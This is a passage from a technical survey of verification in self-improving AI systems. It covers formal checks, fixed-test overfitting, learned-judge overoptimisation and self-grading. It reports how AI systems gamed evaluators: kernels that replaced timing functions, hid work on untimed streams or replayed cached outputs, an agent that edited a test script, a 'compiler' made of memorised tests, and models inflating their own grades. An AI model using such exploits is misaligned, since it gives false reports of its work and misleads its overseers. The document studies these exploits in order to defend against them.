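| Customer service, airline | 13.2% / 68.4% | 44.7% / 25.5% | 52.6% / 0% |

The design guarantees the absence of violations, which is little evidence of usefulness. On the Dafny tasks, for example, the fallback returns the program unchanged, which meets the constraint but does not solve the task. The share of tasks solved is more informative, and it was highest with the constraints in all four cases. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that constraints steer the search towards better agents. The evidence is weaker on the airline tasks, where the percentages correspond to 20 and 17 tasks solved out of 38.

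The guarantee also depends on things that SEVerA assumes are correct, including the tool that translates Dafny into Python, the descriptions of library functions and a set of mathematical axioms. One axiom, as printed, states that for every real number x up to 1, raising x to a higher power never gives a larger result. This is false for x = −1, because (−1)² = 1 is larger than (−1)¹ = −1. The example above uses only non-negative numbers, so the error does not affect it. But in another task, a verifier could use such an axiom to prove something false.

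### Training on verified answers

Wilf and colleagues tested the effect of removing the verifier from a self-improving system. In their system, PSV, one model writes new specifications for Rust programs, and a second model attempts each one ten times, returning code and a proof. Verus checks the attempts, and the system trains the second model on one accepted solution per specification. The cycle then repeats, and the second model's success rates guide the difficulty of the next specifications.

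One experiment skipped the check on solutions and trained on everything the model produced. The table gives the share of problems solved on the first attempt. The last column is for a model trained only on verified solutions to the original problems, with no new specifications.

| Benchmark | PSV | PSV without verification | Verified, original problems only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny2Verus | 65.6% | 31.8% | 34.5% |
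| MBPP | 25.3% | 11.3% | 11.0% |
| HumanEval | 16.2% | 7.8% | 11.0% |

Removing verification cut the success rate by 52% to 55%. The last column shows that, without verification, all the newly invented problems left the model no better overall than verified training on the original ones.

The experiment compares formal verification with no filter. Wilf and colleagues argue that unit tests are easier to exploit because they cover only some inputs, but they did not measure how PSV performs with unit tests instead of Verus.

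A model also wrote the new specifications, and Verus could not check whether they described anything useful, so PSV could have filled its training data with trivial problems. The gains on benchmarks derived from human-written problems suggest that this did not happen to any damaging extent. Progress measured only on a system's own specifications would not provide this evidence.

### Goals without a formal specification

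Most goals have no formal specification. Nobody can write down in logic what makes an essay clear or a customer satisfied. Formal verification has had its clearest successes in areas such as compilers and cryptography, where "correct" already has a precise meaning.

The objection is right about whole tasks, but many tasks have parts that a designer can specify. When the aim is to make an existing program faster, that program can be the specification, as in CryptOpt. The faster version will reproduce any bugs in the original. A verifier can also check that an agent left certain files alone or followed the rules for each refund, even if nobody can define good customer service.

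| Task | What a formal check can settle | What needs a score or a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up cryptographic code | Whether it computes the same function as before | How fast it runs on a given processor |
| Customer service | Whether each action follows the written policy | Whether the customer's problem is solved |
| Mathematical research | Whether the proof establishes the stated theorem | Whether the theorem is worth proving |
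| Fixing a software bug | Whether stated properties of the program still hold | Whether the change is what the user wanted |

The right-hand column can matter more than the middle one. SEVerA's customer-service agents broke none of the specified rules but failed to resolve nearly half of the requests. Goodhart's law also applies to the score that ranks the candidates that pass the gate.

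## How fixed tests are exploited and overfitted

A proof about the sorting routine covers every list, but most evaluators only run a candidate on some lists and check the results. The score is an estimate from a sample, and it can mislead even if no candidate can tamper with the evaluator. A candidate may do well on what the tests check and badly on what they leave out. Scores are also noisy, so a loop that keeps the highest-scoring candidates tends to keep ones that were lucky.

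### Conditions checked at separate points

AlphaEvolve exploited verifiers that checked only at separate points whether a function was positive. A function can pass such a check and still be negative between the points. Suppose a verifier checks a function at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The function cos(200πx) equals 1 at every one of these points and −1 halfway between them, so it passes although it is negative on half of the interval. If the grid is made finer, the search can still pass by finding a function that oscillates faster. Checking at random points would catch this function almost at once, but would probably miss one with a single narrow dip below zero.

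A designer can repair the verifier by making it check something that implies the condition everywhere. If the slope of f is never steeper than L and the grid points are h apart, every x is within h/2 of a checked point, so:

```
f(x)  ≥  (lowest checked value) − L·h/2
```

The verifier accepts only if the right-hand side is positive. For the cosine, L is 200π and the bound is 1 − π, or about −2.1, so the verifier rejects it. A function whose slope never exceeds 2 passes if every checked value is above 0.01. The repaired verifier is sound but incomplete, since it rejects some functions that are positive everywhere but come close to zero. The verifier must compute L itself, because a candidate could otherwise supply a value that is too small.

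### Kernels that borrowed the right answer

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an evolutionary system in which language models write and speed up GPU kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor. According to Import AI (2025), an AI research newsletter, the company claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over the same operations in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. A reader on Twitter then examined some of the kernels and could not confirm the results. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's admission that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let it avoid the correctness check in some cases.

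*Kevin* (2025) describes a similar flaw in KernelBench, a benchmark of kernel-writing tasks. The evaluation code ran the reference program first and the candidate second, and the candidate's output could occupy memory that still held the reference's answer. A kernel that computed only part of the answer therefore passed. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists kernels that do nothing among the common exploits. The Kevin team fixed the flaw by running the candidate first.

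*EvoEngineer* (2025) tested the kernels Sakana AI had released. The median speed-up over ordinary PyTorch fell from 1.13 to 0.82, so the typical kernel was slower than the code it replaced, and the number of successful tasks fell from 63 to 22. The comparison is rough because the original figures came from scripts the company had not published. When *EvoEngineer* repeated the search with the flaw fixed, the median speed-up was 1.10. So the method works, but the typical gain is far below the headline figures.

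Sakana AI's page now has a revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, with a new benchmark that tests kernels under more varied conditions. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) reports that the revised work includes kernels that pass KernelBench's checks with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times, some by storing the outputs for particular inputs. *Kernel Contracts* attributes the problem to the lack of a requirement that kernels also work on input shapes the benchmark has held back.

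Later benchmarks have met other exploits. In *CUDA-L1* (2025), a system trained by reinforcement learning moved work onto extra CUDA streams, which are separate queues of GPU work, and the timer missed it. The reported 18-fold speed-up was entirely artificial. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) rejected 589 kernels, or 14.5% of all submissions:

| What the kernel did | Submissions |
|---|---|
| Calculated at lower precision than required, then converted the result | 259 |
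| Replaced a timing function to report a shorter time | 134 |
| Moved work onto streams that the timer did not record | 100 |
| Stored the correct output during the check and replayed it during timing | 67 |
| Other exploits | 29 |

Isolation would stop the kernels that replaced a timing function. The three other named exploits do not change the evaluator's code, so stopping them requires better tests: a stricter limit on numerical error, a timer that waits for all streams to finish, and new inputs for every timed run.

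### Visible gains and hidden results

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 workshop study at the machine-learning conference ICLR, estimated how often apparent progress is false, which individual exploits do not show. It gave every task a visible score that guided the search and a hidden score that did not. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) reprint the study alongside their later work in *SpecBench*.

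The study used 43 kernel tasks from KernelBench and 10 algorithm tasks from ALE-Bench, such as scheduling and packing. For a kernel, the visible score was its speed in isolation, and the hidden score was the training speed of a whole model that used it. For an algorithm, the visible score came from a few test cases and the hidden score from the full set. Each search ran for 100 steps, with three trials for every task and set-up. The researchers counted a result as reward hacking if the visible score improved and the hidden score did not.

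By this measure, 73.8% of the kernel results and 46.8% of the algorithm results were reward hacking. The table gives the rates for the basic search.

| Model | Kernel tasks | Algorithm tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0% ± 0.8 | 43.3% ± 19.3 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% ± 4.1 | 55.7% ± 5.8 |
| Claude-Opus-4.5 | 84.0% ± 3.1 | 33.3% ± 13.1 |

Longer searches made the problem worse. On the kernel tasks, the gap between visible and hidden success grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the search finds most of the real improvements in its early steps and later increasingly selects changes that help only the visible score.

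These rates include more than cheating. Some kernels took shortcuts, such as switching off the gradients needed for training, but a kernel can also be faster in isolation without measurably speeding up a whole model. If it takes up 1% of the training time, doubling its speed saves 0.5%, which ordinary variation in timing can hide. On the algorithm tasks, "reward hacking" means only that a program overfitted the visible cases. The result is equally bad for a loop that relies on the visible score, because in each case it keeps a change that does not help.

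The other four configurations asked the agent to review its own search for signs of reward hacking. Three did so after a random 10%, 15% or 20% of steps, and one after every apparent improvement. On the kernel tasks, reviewing after 15% of steps lowered the rate from 78.5% to 61.5%, but the rate was 81.6% with reviews after 10% of steps and 79.9% after 20%. There is no obvious reason why only the middle setting would work, so this reduction may be due to chance. Reviewing every apparent improvement lowered the rate to 59.1% on the kernel tasks but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on the algorithm tasks.

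SpecBench, the later benchmark, extends the comparison to 30 large programs, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them, as users would. For a database, a visible test might join two tables, and a hidden one might also group the rows and filter the groups. The specification already requires all of this. Agents got close to full marks on the visible tests but often scored far lower on the hidden ones. The worst gaps grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. Many other failures were probably honest ones, in which the agent built each feature but could not make them work together.

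Careful work can also produce a gap between visible and hidden test scores. CCC, a C compiler built with human guidance and a large test suite, passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. It handled valid programs well but accepted many invalid ones. The test suite used to build it contained only valid programs, so nothing in the development process rewarded rejecting invalid ones.

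Selection on a fixed score does not always increase reward hacking. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports that reward hacking declined along a line of self-improved agents, measured on kernel tasks not used to select them. The study does not identify which changes caused the decline. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) notes that evidence on more capable models is also mixed. These models had smaller gaps in SpecBench, but several other evaluations found that they cheated more.

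### Picking the luckiest candidate

A test without gaps still gives a noisy score. Suppose 1,000 candidates all have a true success rate of 50%, and the loop measures each one on its own random sample of 625 tasks. The *standard error*, the typical size of a chance deviation, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 625) = 0.02, or 2 points. The scores are approximately normally distributed, so the highest of the 1,000 is on average about 3.24 standard errors above the mean. The winner therefore scores about 56.5%, 6.5 points above its true rate.

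| Equally good candidates | Average overestimate of the winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points |
| 1,000 | 6.5 points |
| 10,000 | 7.7 points |

If all the candidates face the same tasks, an easy set raises every score without changing the ranking. Luck then affects which candidate wins only if it differs between candidates.

Selection is still useful when the candidates differ in ability, but much of the winner's lead is luck. Suppose their true success rates have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the standard error is still 2 points. On average, 1² / (1² + 2²), or one fifth, of a candidate's apparent lead is real. The winner of 1,000 candidates appears to be 7.2 points above average but is actually about 1.4 points above. The best candidate is about 3.2 points above average, so the loop probably doesn't select it.

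A lucky score can also block later progress if the archive stores it permanently. In the first example, a new candidate that is truly 3 points better than the incumbent scores 53% on average but has to beat a recorded 56.5%, which it does about 4% of the time. If the runtime measures both versions again on new tasks, the better one scores higher about 86% of the time. The incumbent's new score has no upward bias because the loop did not use those tasks to select it.

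### What each verdict reveals

New tasks are often scarce, so designers reuse a hidden set of tasks. The loop then gains some information about that set from each verdict, even if the verdict is only "accept" or "reject", as in SEAL.

To see how much a loop could learn, fix all of its random choices before it starts. The first candidate cannot depend on the hidden tests. The second can depend on one verdict, so there are two possible second candidates, then four possible third ones, and so on. Over k rounds, the number of candidates that the loop could ever submit is:

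```
1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 2^(k−1)  =  2^k − 1
```

Hoeffding's inequality limits the error for a single candidate chosen without knowledge of the tests. On n independent tests with scores between 0 and 1, the probability that its average is wrong by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). The *union bound* says that the probability of at least one error is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities. Multiplying by 2^k and setting the result to 5% gives:

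```
ε  =  √( (k·ln 2 + ln 40) / 2n )
```

With 95% confidence, every score in the run is then within ε of its true value. The table compares this case, for 1,000 hidden tests, with that of a fixed list of candidates the designer wrote before any verdict.

| Rounds | Candidates fixed in advance | Candidates that depend on verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 points | 7.3 points |
| 100 | 6.4 points | 19 points |
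| 1,000 | 7.3 points | 59 points |

These figures are guarantees, and actual errors may be much smaller. The difference between the columns shows how much error adaptation can add. Returning the exact number of tests passed gives 1,001 possible answers instead of two, and the guarantee weakens to about 18 points after only 10 rounds. Limiting the number of acceptances strengthens the guarantee. If the loop stops at its fifth acceptance, 100 rounds allow about 79 million possible candidates, far fewer than 2^100, and the error is at most about 10.5 points.

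*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) describes an extreme case in which the loop defeats a hidden test through repeated attempts. The evaluator secretly picks one of N tasks, and candidate j can solve only task j. Each candidate, considered alone, has a 1 in N chance of passing. But every rejection rules out one task, so after j − 1 rejections the next candidate's chance is 1 in N − j + 1. If the loop tries all N candidates, one is certain to pass, even though each can solve only one task and the chosen task stays secret until a candidate passes.

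Cynthia Dwork and colleagues began the research on reusable held-out data in 2015 with *Preserving statistical validity in adaptive data analysis*. Their methods add random noise to the answers so that no single hidden case has much influence on them. One method compares the visible and hidden scores, returning the visible score if the two roughly agree and the hidden score with added noise if they don't. The hidden set then lasts for many more rounds. Lu points out that rerunning the candidates with new random seeds is no substitute, because the loop is still adapting to the same tests.

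### New tests for every decision

Lu's own rule for selecting a successor avoids reuse. For each decision, the runtime draws m new tasks, runs the candidate and the incumbent on each, and records the difference between their scores, which lies between −1 and 1. It accepts the candidate only if:

```
average difference  >  τ + b + √( 2·ln(1/δ) / m )
```

Here τ is the improvement the designer requires, b is an allowance for differences between the tests and real use, and δ is the permitted probability of a wrong acceptance in this decision. The probability that the run ever accepts a candidate without the required improvement is then at most the sum of all the δ values. The guarantee has four conditions:

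- The designer fixes the candidate, the threshold and the number of tasks before seeing any results. Adding tasks until the candidate passes breaks the guarantee.
- The new tasks are independent of each other and of everything the loop has seen.
- Every decision counts towards the total, including rejections.
- The allowance b has a justification from outside the test results.

The rule requires large gains or many new tasks. With 100 decisions and a total error of 5%, each δ is 0.0005. A candidate then has to appear more than 12 points better on 1,000 new tasks, even if τ and b are zero. For an observed gain of 2 points to pass, each decision would need about 38,000 new tasks. These requirements are high partly because the rule allows for the worst possible variation. If the two versions differ on only 10% of tasks, the standard error of the gain is about 1 point on 1,000 tasks, and a conventional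 normal approximation would require a gain of about 3.3 points.

The allowance b covers gaps in the tests that more tests of the same sort cannot reveal. In another of Lu's examples, the test always reports a gain of 1 when the real change is a loss of 1. Every new result makes the wrong conclusion look more certain, and only an allowance of 2 prevents this error. SEAL does not meet Lu's conditions as it stands, because it reuses a hidden audit across proposals. Lu offers proofs and constructed cases but no experiments on language-model agents, so the work does not show how often real loops fail in these ways.

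Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, likewise add up the error of each step and require new reference data after every adoption. Their rule treats tasks the agent used to fail separately from tasks it used to solve. Suppose an agent fails 40% of its tasks, and the designer tolerates an average change of 5 points on the others. If those changes were all losses, they would lower the overall score by 0.6 × 5 = 3 points, so improvement on the failed tasks must add more than 3 points, plus a margin for measurement error. Near a perfect score, the remaining gains are too small to clear that margin, so the rule can't confirm an improvement even if one exists.

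### When hidden tests add little

One experiment appears to weaken the case for held-out tests. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems in a workspace where they could read and edit the tests. The researchers held out a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and ran them after the agent had finished. They also had language models read the solutions and judge whether the agent had cheated. The judges were highly effective on clearly stated problems, and the held-out tests added very little.

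Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI made 435 attempts at the 145 clearly stated problems. Nine solutions passed the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Going by the published percentages, two of these were reward hacks, three were heuristics that worked only on some inputs, and four were honest attempts that missed a case or ran too slowly. Three more heuristics, all from Claude Code, passed every test.

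The held-out tests came from the same set as the visible ones, so they missed the same kinds of cases. A heuristic that worked on one group would usually work on the other. There were also few held-out tests, and a solution that fails on 5% of inputs passes ten random tests about 60% of the time. SpecBench found large gaps between visible and hidden test results because its hidden tests checked combinations that the visible ones did not. Gabor and colleagues suggest that weak test suites may explain part of their result.

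The experiment by Gabor and colleagues was designed to detect cheating, not to select programs. They therefore counted an honest solution that failed a hidden test as a false alarm, but an evolutionary loop should reject that solution because it does not work. Gemini once edited the test script but submitted a correct program, which was worth keeping despite the reward hacking. Each agent also worked on a problem only once, without the hundreds of rounds of selection that make overfitting worse. Held-out tests can therefore be necessary for measuring progress even if they are poor at detecting intent.

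### Tests for proposing, selecting and reporting

Zhou and colleagues warn that adaptation to the evaluator can look like general progress when a designer reuses related cases to build updates, choose between them and report the result. The designer can prevent this by keeping a separate set of tests for each of these three steps.

| Use | Who sees the tests | What the loop learns | When to replace them |
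|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing changes | The agent | Full results and error messages | When they no longer reveal faults |
| Selecting candidates | Only the trusted runtime | Accept or reject | After a fixed number of decisions |
| Reporting the result | Nobody until the run has ended | Nothing | After one use |

In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), each task has a scorer in the workspace that gives the agent feedback, which the agent can read and sometimes edit. A second evaluator, in an isolated container, independently recalculates the result on data the agent never receives.

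The sets should differ in content as well as access. For the sorting routine, the agent could work with short lists, and the runtime could generate new random lists for every decision, since it can make as many as it needs. The final test could use long lists from real records, along with empty lists and lists with many repeated values.

Splitting tests into separate sets is harder when people have to write each one. If a team has 1,000 tasks and uses 600 for proposing, 300 for selecting and 100 for the final report, a success rate of 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points during selection and 5 in the report. Merging the sets would make the figures more precise but would not remove the bias from having selected on the same tasks. If the team revises the system after seeing the final score and runs the loop again, those 100 tasks have become selection tests, and the next report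 needs new ones.

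## What fails when the verifier is a trained model

No program can calculate the right score for a goal without a formal specification, such as a good summary or a satisfied customer. People can judge such work, but having them grade thousands of candidates is too expensive, and their preferences are noisy, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. Designers therefore often use a *learned judge*, a trained model that scores or accepts outputs. Some judges are *reward models*, which learn from people's choices between pairs of answers. Others are general language models given grading instructions.

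The way a learned judge fails depends on its place in the loop:

| Arrangement | What the loop optimises | Where the error enters |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen judge | The score from a judge that never changes | The search finds outputs that the judge overrates |
| Retrained judge | The score from a judge that changes every round | The outputs under judgement also train the judge |
| Self-judging | A model's grade for its own work | One model produces both the answer and the grade |

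Most of the experiments below train the weights of a language model, the policy, instead of selecting among programs.

### Overoptimising a frozen judge

A judge that is right most of the time can still be a poor target for a search. *No Free Checker*, a 2026 survey of verifiers for robots, points out that a judge's errors tend to average out when it ranks outputs produced without using its scores. When a search uses the scores, one rare type of output that the judge overrates can make the scores useless, because the search looks for such outputs.

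In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this develops. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. This model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models and tracked the large model's score, called the "gold" score.

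They used two methods. Best-of-n generates n answers and keeps the one the judge scores highest, much like one round of an evolutionary loop. The other method was reinforcement learning. With both, the gold score rose at first and later fell, even though the small judge's score kept rising. Two formulas fitted the results:

```
best-of-n:               R = d·(α − β·d)
reinforcement learning:  R = d·(α − β·ln d)
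```

R is the gain in gold score. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from their starting values. For best-of-n, this divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The coefficient α reflects how much the optimisation helps at first, and β reflects how quickly the judge's errors reduce that gain.

Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gain would peak at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers and fall to 1.16 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it with an experiment that went up to n = 60,000.

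Larger judges had a smaller β, and more training data also helped. Judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Penalizing the model for moving too far from the original did no more than stopping training early would.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those in the judge's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the judge would keep rewarding length even after extra length stopped helping. Random noise in the scores cannot explain the fall, because selecting on ordinary noise makes the real gain smaller than the apparent one, but the real gain still grows.

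*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. The study used GPT-4's comparisons as the gold score. Both studies used a model as the standard of truth, so neither measures how far that model's judgments differ from what people want.

### Frozen judges on newer models

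*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained policies by reinforcement learning against language-model judges and tested them on 200 held-out problems with known answers. In one set-up, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 0.57 to 0.91. Accuracy showed no detectable gain with any combination of policy and judge. It stayed flat under one of the stronger judges and fell under weaker ones. One policy's accuracy fell from about 0.33 to 0.09 with one weak judge and to 0.02 with another. As in the earlier work, there was a gap between the judge's score and true accuracy, but accuracy did not improve at first as it did in the 2022 curves.

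Accuracy on the training problems was also misleading, because it rose in 11 of the 12 set-ups. During training, the policy samples its answers at random. In two set-ups that the study tested on held-out problems, the accuracy of sampled answers rose by 0.13 and 0.23, but the accuracy of the policy's most likely answer changed by only 0.004 and 0.035. Training made the policy give its most likely answer more often without detectably improving that answer.

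A judge that works on one task can also fail on another. Lin (2026), in *When Good Verifiers Go Bad*, used two frozen Gemini models to judge smaller models that answer questions about images. Each smaller model wrote four answers per question and was then trained to prefer the one the judge scored highest over the one it scored lowest.

On MathVista, a visual mathematics benchmark, accuracy rose by 9.6 points on the training questions and by 8.0 points on held-out ones. On MMMU, which covers 30 subject groups, the average over six combinations of policy and judge rose by 3.5 points on the training questions but fell by 1.4 on held-out ones, and the training results gave no sign of the drop.

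Even with perfect labels, most of what the policies learned did not carry over to held-out questions. When Lin used the correct answers instead of the judge to decide which response to prefer, MMMU accuracy rose by 6.7 points on the training questions but only 0.8 points on held-out ones. The judge's mistakes made the results slightly worse.

Lin separates these two causes by treating each training update as a direction and measuring two angles. The first is between the judge's update and the update that correct labels would give. The second is between the correct-label update on the training questions and the correct-label update on held-out questions. If the two angles add up to less than 90 degrees, a small enough step along the judge's update is certain to help on the held-out questions. The sum was 79 degrees in a MathVista test and 140 degrees in an MMMU test. In the MMMU test, the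 judge's update did point slightly in the wrong direction, though a sum above 90 degrees does not by itself prove that an update will do harm.

The evidence that the judge did harm on MMMU is weak. The held-out set has only 200 questions, which gives a single score a standard error of about 3.5 points, and one of the six combinations accounts for more than half of the net loss. Lin's remedy has somewhat better support. Training only on pairs where the judge's confidence in the preferred answer was at least 0.9 turned the average loss into a gain of 1.0 point and beat the unfiltered version in all six combinations.

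### Retraining the judge on the candidates' outputs

A frozen judge that fails because the outputs have moved away from its training data can be retrained on the new outputs. Gao and colleagues estimate that in reinforcement learning, covering the same total distance d in k rounds, with a new judge for each, raises the final gold score by β·d·ln k. They did not test the estimate's assumptions that α and β stay the same and that the distances add up. The most important assumption is that every round gets new labels from the gold standard.

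Without such labels, the policy and the judge can *co-adapt*. The policy produces more of what the judge rewards, and the judge, trained on those outputs, learns to score them as normal. Their agreement then rises whether or not the work improves, which makes scores ambiguous in the same way as letting an agent edit its own executable tests.

*Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) tested an extreme version in which one small set of added weights was used both to write programs and to judge them. The model solved a larger share of its training problems, but its score on HumanEval, a separate benchmark of programming problems, fell. In a comparison run without co-evolution, training results also improved, and the HumanEval score stayed near its starting level. By the fifth round, the combined model had moved about 34 times as far from the original model as the comparison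 run had, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (0.082 against 0.0024). It was no better at repairing faulty programs, with 3 successes out of 36 compared with 4 out of 34 at the start.

The cause may be conflicting training targets rather than a lenient judge. The shared weights had to produce whole programs for some targets and a single letter, A or B, for others. The study lists this conflict among its explanations, and giving the judge separate weights would remove it.

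### Why scores from different rounds are not comparable

A judge's measured quality can fall sharply even if the judge has not changed. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows this with school mathematics problems. An answer succeeds if it is correct and in the required format, but a separate judge checks only the format. Such judges are usually measured by AUC, the probability that the judge scores a random success above a random failure, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5.

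Let q be the share of failures that have the right format but the wrong answer. A perfect format judge ranks every success above the badly formatted failures, and it gives the other failures the same score as a success. So:

```
AUC  =  (1 − q)·1 + q·½  =  1 − q/2
```

After training, the policy almost always got the format right, and q had risen from 0.16 to 0.96. A perfect format judge would have had an AUC of 0.92 before training and 0.52 after. The learned format judge's AUC fell similarly, from 0.92 to 0.51, though it could still tell successes from badly formatted answers almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.99 both before and after training.

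An operator who takes the fall as a sign that the judge is broken may retrain it on the new outputs and damage a judge that was working, because those outputs contain hardly any formatting mistakes to learn from. In a test on comments labelled by emotion, a judge that had only eight examples of the failure it was meant to detect reached an AUC of 0.545 in detecting it, even though the labels were correct.

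Scoring judges on their own job can also favour the worse of two judges. In the same test, a specialist judge scored 0.68 on its own job and a less focused one scored 0.57, but when measured against overall success, the specialist scored 0.44 and the other 0.68. Cieślak and Łubiński chose this pair of emotions afterwards to illustrate the effect, so it shows that the reversal can happen but not how often it does. In a further experiment, on ECG data and with preregistered predictions, retraining on overall success damaged the judge and led to more violations of the constraint it was supposed to check. Keeping examples of the old failures in the training data prevented the damage.

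Some judges do improve through retraining. *J-Zero* (2026) trains a task writer, a solver and a judge together. The judge's accuracy on RM-Bench, an outside benchmark for reward models, rose from 92.6% to 94.0% overall and from 85.1% to 89.9% on the hardest comparisons. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) found that training an evaluator on the current policy's answers worked better than continuing to train it on the old policy's answers, which could make it worse.

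The *J-Zero* result is convincing evidence of the judge's general ability because RM-Bench stayed the same throughout. The judge could still misjudge the solver's newest outputs, which are not in the benchmark, so there is reason to check an updated judge against both a fixed benchmark and freshly labelled solver outputs.

### When a model grades itself

A model that receives its own grade, from 0 to 1, as its reward can always award itself a 1, just as an agent can write tests that every policy passes. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested whether models learn to do this. ("Wireheading" means manipulating the measurement of reward instead of earning it.)

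They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and write one-sentence summaries. Each run lasted 500 rounds under one of three conditions:

- In "Control", the model gave no grade, and an external score was the reward.
- In "Honest", the model graded itself, but the external score was still the reward.
- In "Selfgrade", the model's own grade was the reward.

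The last two conditions use the same grading prompt, so any difference between them comes from the link between grade and reward. On summaries, Llama's reward under Selfgrade rose to about 0.95, while its external score was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under Control. The average grade exceeded the external score by about 0.92 under Selfgrade and 0.55 under Honest. On film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, the gap under Selfgrade was only about 0.20. Mistral still reached an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic while inflating its grades, so a model can learn to do a task and to inflate its grades at the same time.

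The external score for summaries was ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference summary. A good summary in different words scores badly, so part of the 0.55 under Honest may come from the metric rather than overconfidence. This does not affect the comparison between the two conditions. The models are small by current standards, and inflating a single number is one of the simplest forms of tampering.

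Self-judging can also fail when the model cannot set its score directly. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), Gemma-3-12B answered mathematics problems and judged its own answers without access to the correct ones. In three of five runs, the share of answers it accepted rose by 16 to 21 percentage points, but the share that were right did not change significantly. In those runs, it accepted 54% of wrong answers at the start and 75% to 82% by the end. The other two runs did not show this failure, so an operator who ran the loop only once might well have missed it.

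### The self-verification cliff

A model may also use its own judgement only to choose among finished answers. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain tested this on 86 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition whose whole-number answers can be graded exactly. GPT-5.4-mini wrote eight answers to each problem. At least one was correct for 54.7% of the problems, but the model chose a correct one for only 41.9%.

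The model found a correct answer to 47 problems and selected a correct one for 36. Jain calculates that self-selection recovered 36% of the possible gain from having eight answers, which implies that a single answer would have been right about 35% of the time. The model's judgement therefore helped, but left most of the gain unused. Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43% of its possible gain.

Jain also reports that the gap grows with ability and that an outside judge helps only if it is at least as capable as the model it judges. Both claims need more evidence. The first is based on two models. The second is based on small differences, since a stronger judge from another model family raised the result by 3.5 points (three problems) and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3 points (two problems).

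### Why polling a judge does not remove its bias

If a judge is unreliable, asking it several times and taking the majority verdict seems a natural fix. Lu proves when this works. The theorem covers a checker with some randomness in its verdicts and makes three demands:

- Every run must examine the same answer and the same evidence.
- The runs must be independent.
- For each answer, the probability of acceptance must be either at least 2/3 or at most 1/3.

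The probability that the majority of N runs differs from the checker's more likely verdict is then at most e^(−N/18). This bound falls below 1% when N reaches 83, although far fewer runs are often enough in practice. In Lu's example, a checker gives the right verdict with probability 3/4. Taking the majority of three runs reduces the chance of error from 1/4 to 5/32. Accepting an answer if any of the three runs accepts it raises the chance of accepting a wrong answer to 37/64.

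The theorem shows that voting preserves what the checker accepts, but not that the checker accepts the right things, which is a separate assumption. If a checker accepts a certain wrong answer 80% of the time because it is long and confident, a majority vote of three accepts it about 90% of the time, and a larger panel accepts it almost always.

Across many answers, the same bias appears as correlation between the votes, which is why Lu excludes correlated judge calls from the theorem. Suppose a judge always accepts 10% of wrong answers, those with a certain misleading style, and accepts each of the others with probability 1/4:

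| Votes | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32.5% |
| 3 | 24.1% |
| Very many | 10.0% |

Voting removes the random errors but not the shared ones. An evolutionary loop would then select for the misleading style, and the 10% would grow towards 100%.

Using a different model as the second judge helps only if it has different blind spots. In the experiment that trained Gemma on its own verdicts, a judge from another family, Qwen3-4B, also checked the resulting answers. In the runs where Gemma had become too lenient, Qwen's acceptance of wrong answers also rose, from 35% to more than 60%, because the policy had learned to write wrong answers that convince judges in general. In a clean run, Qwen's acceptance rate hardly changed.

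### Measuring a judge before relying on it

The most important figure for a gate is the *false-acceptance rate*, the share of bad work it lets through. *TeamBench* (2026) compared the verdicts of language-model verifiers with those of a program in 1,083 runs by teams of agents. The verifiers rejected only 6.6% of valid work but accepted 49.4% of work that failed the program's check. The false-acceptance rate ranged from 36% to 77% across model providers.

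These rates are worse for an evolutionary loop than they look, because most candidates are not improvements. If half of the candidates were good, about 35% of those that passed such a verifier would be bad, and if only one in ten were good, 83% would be.

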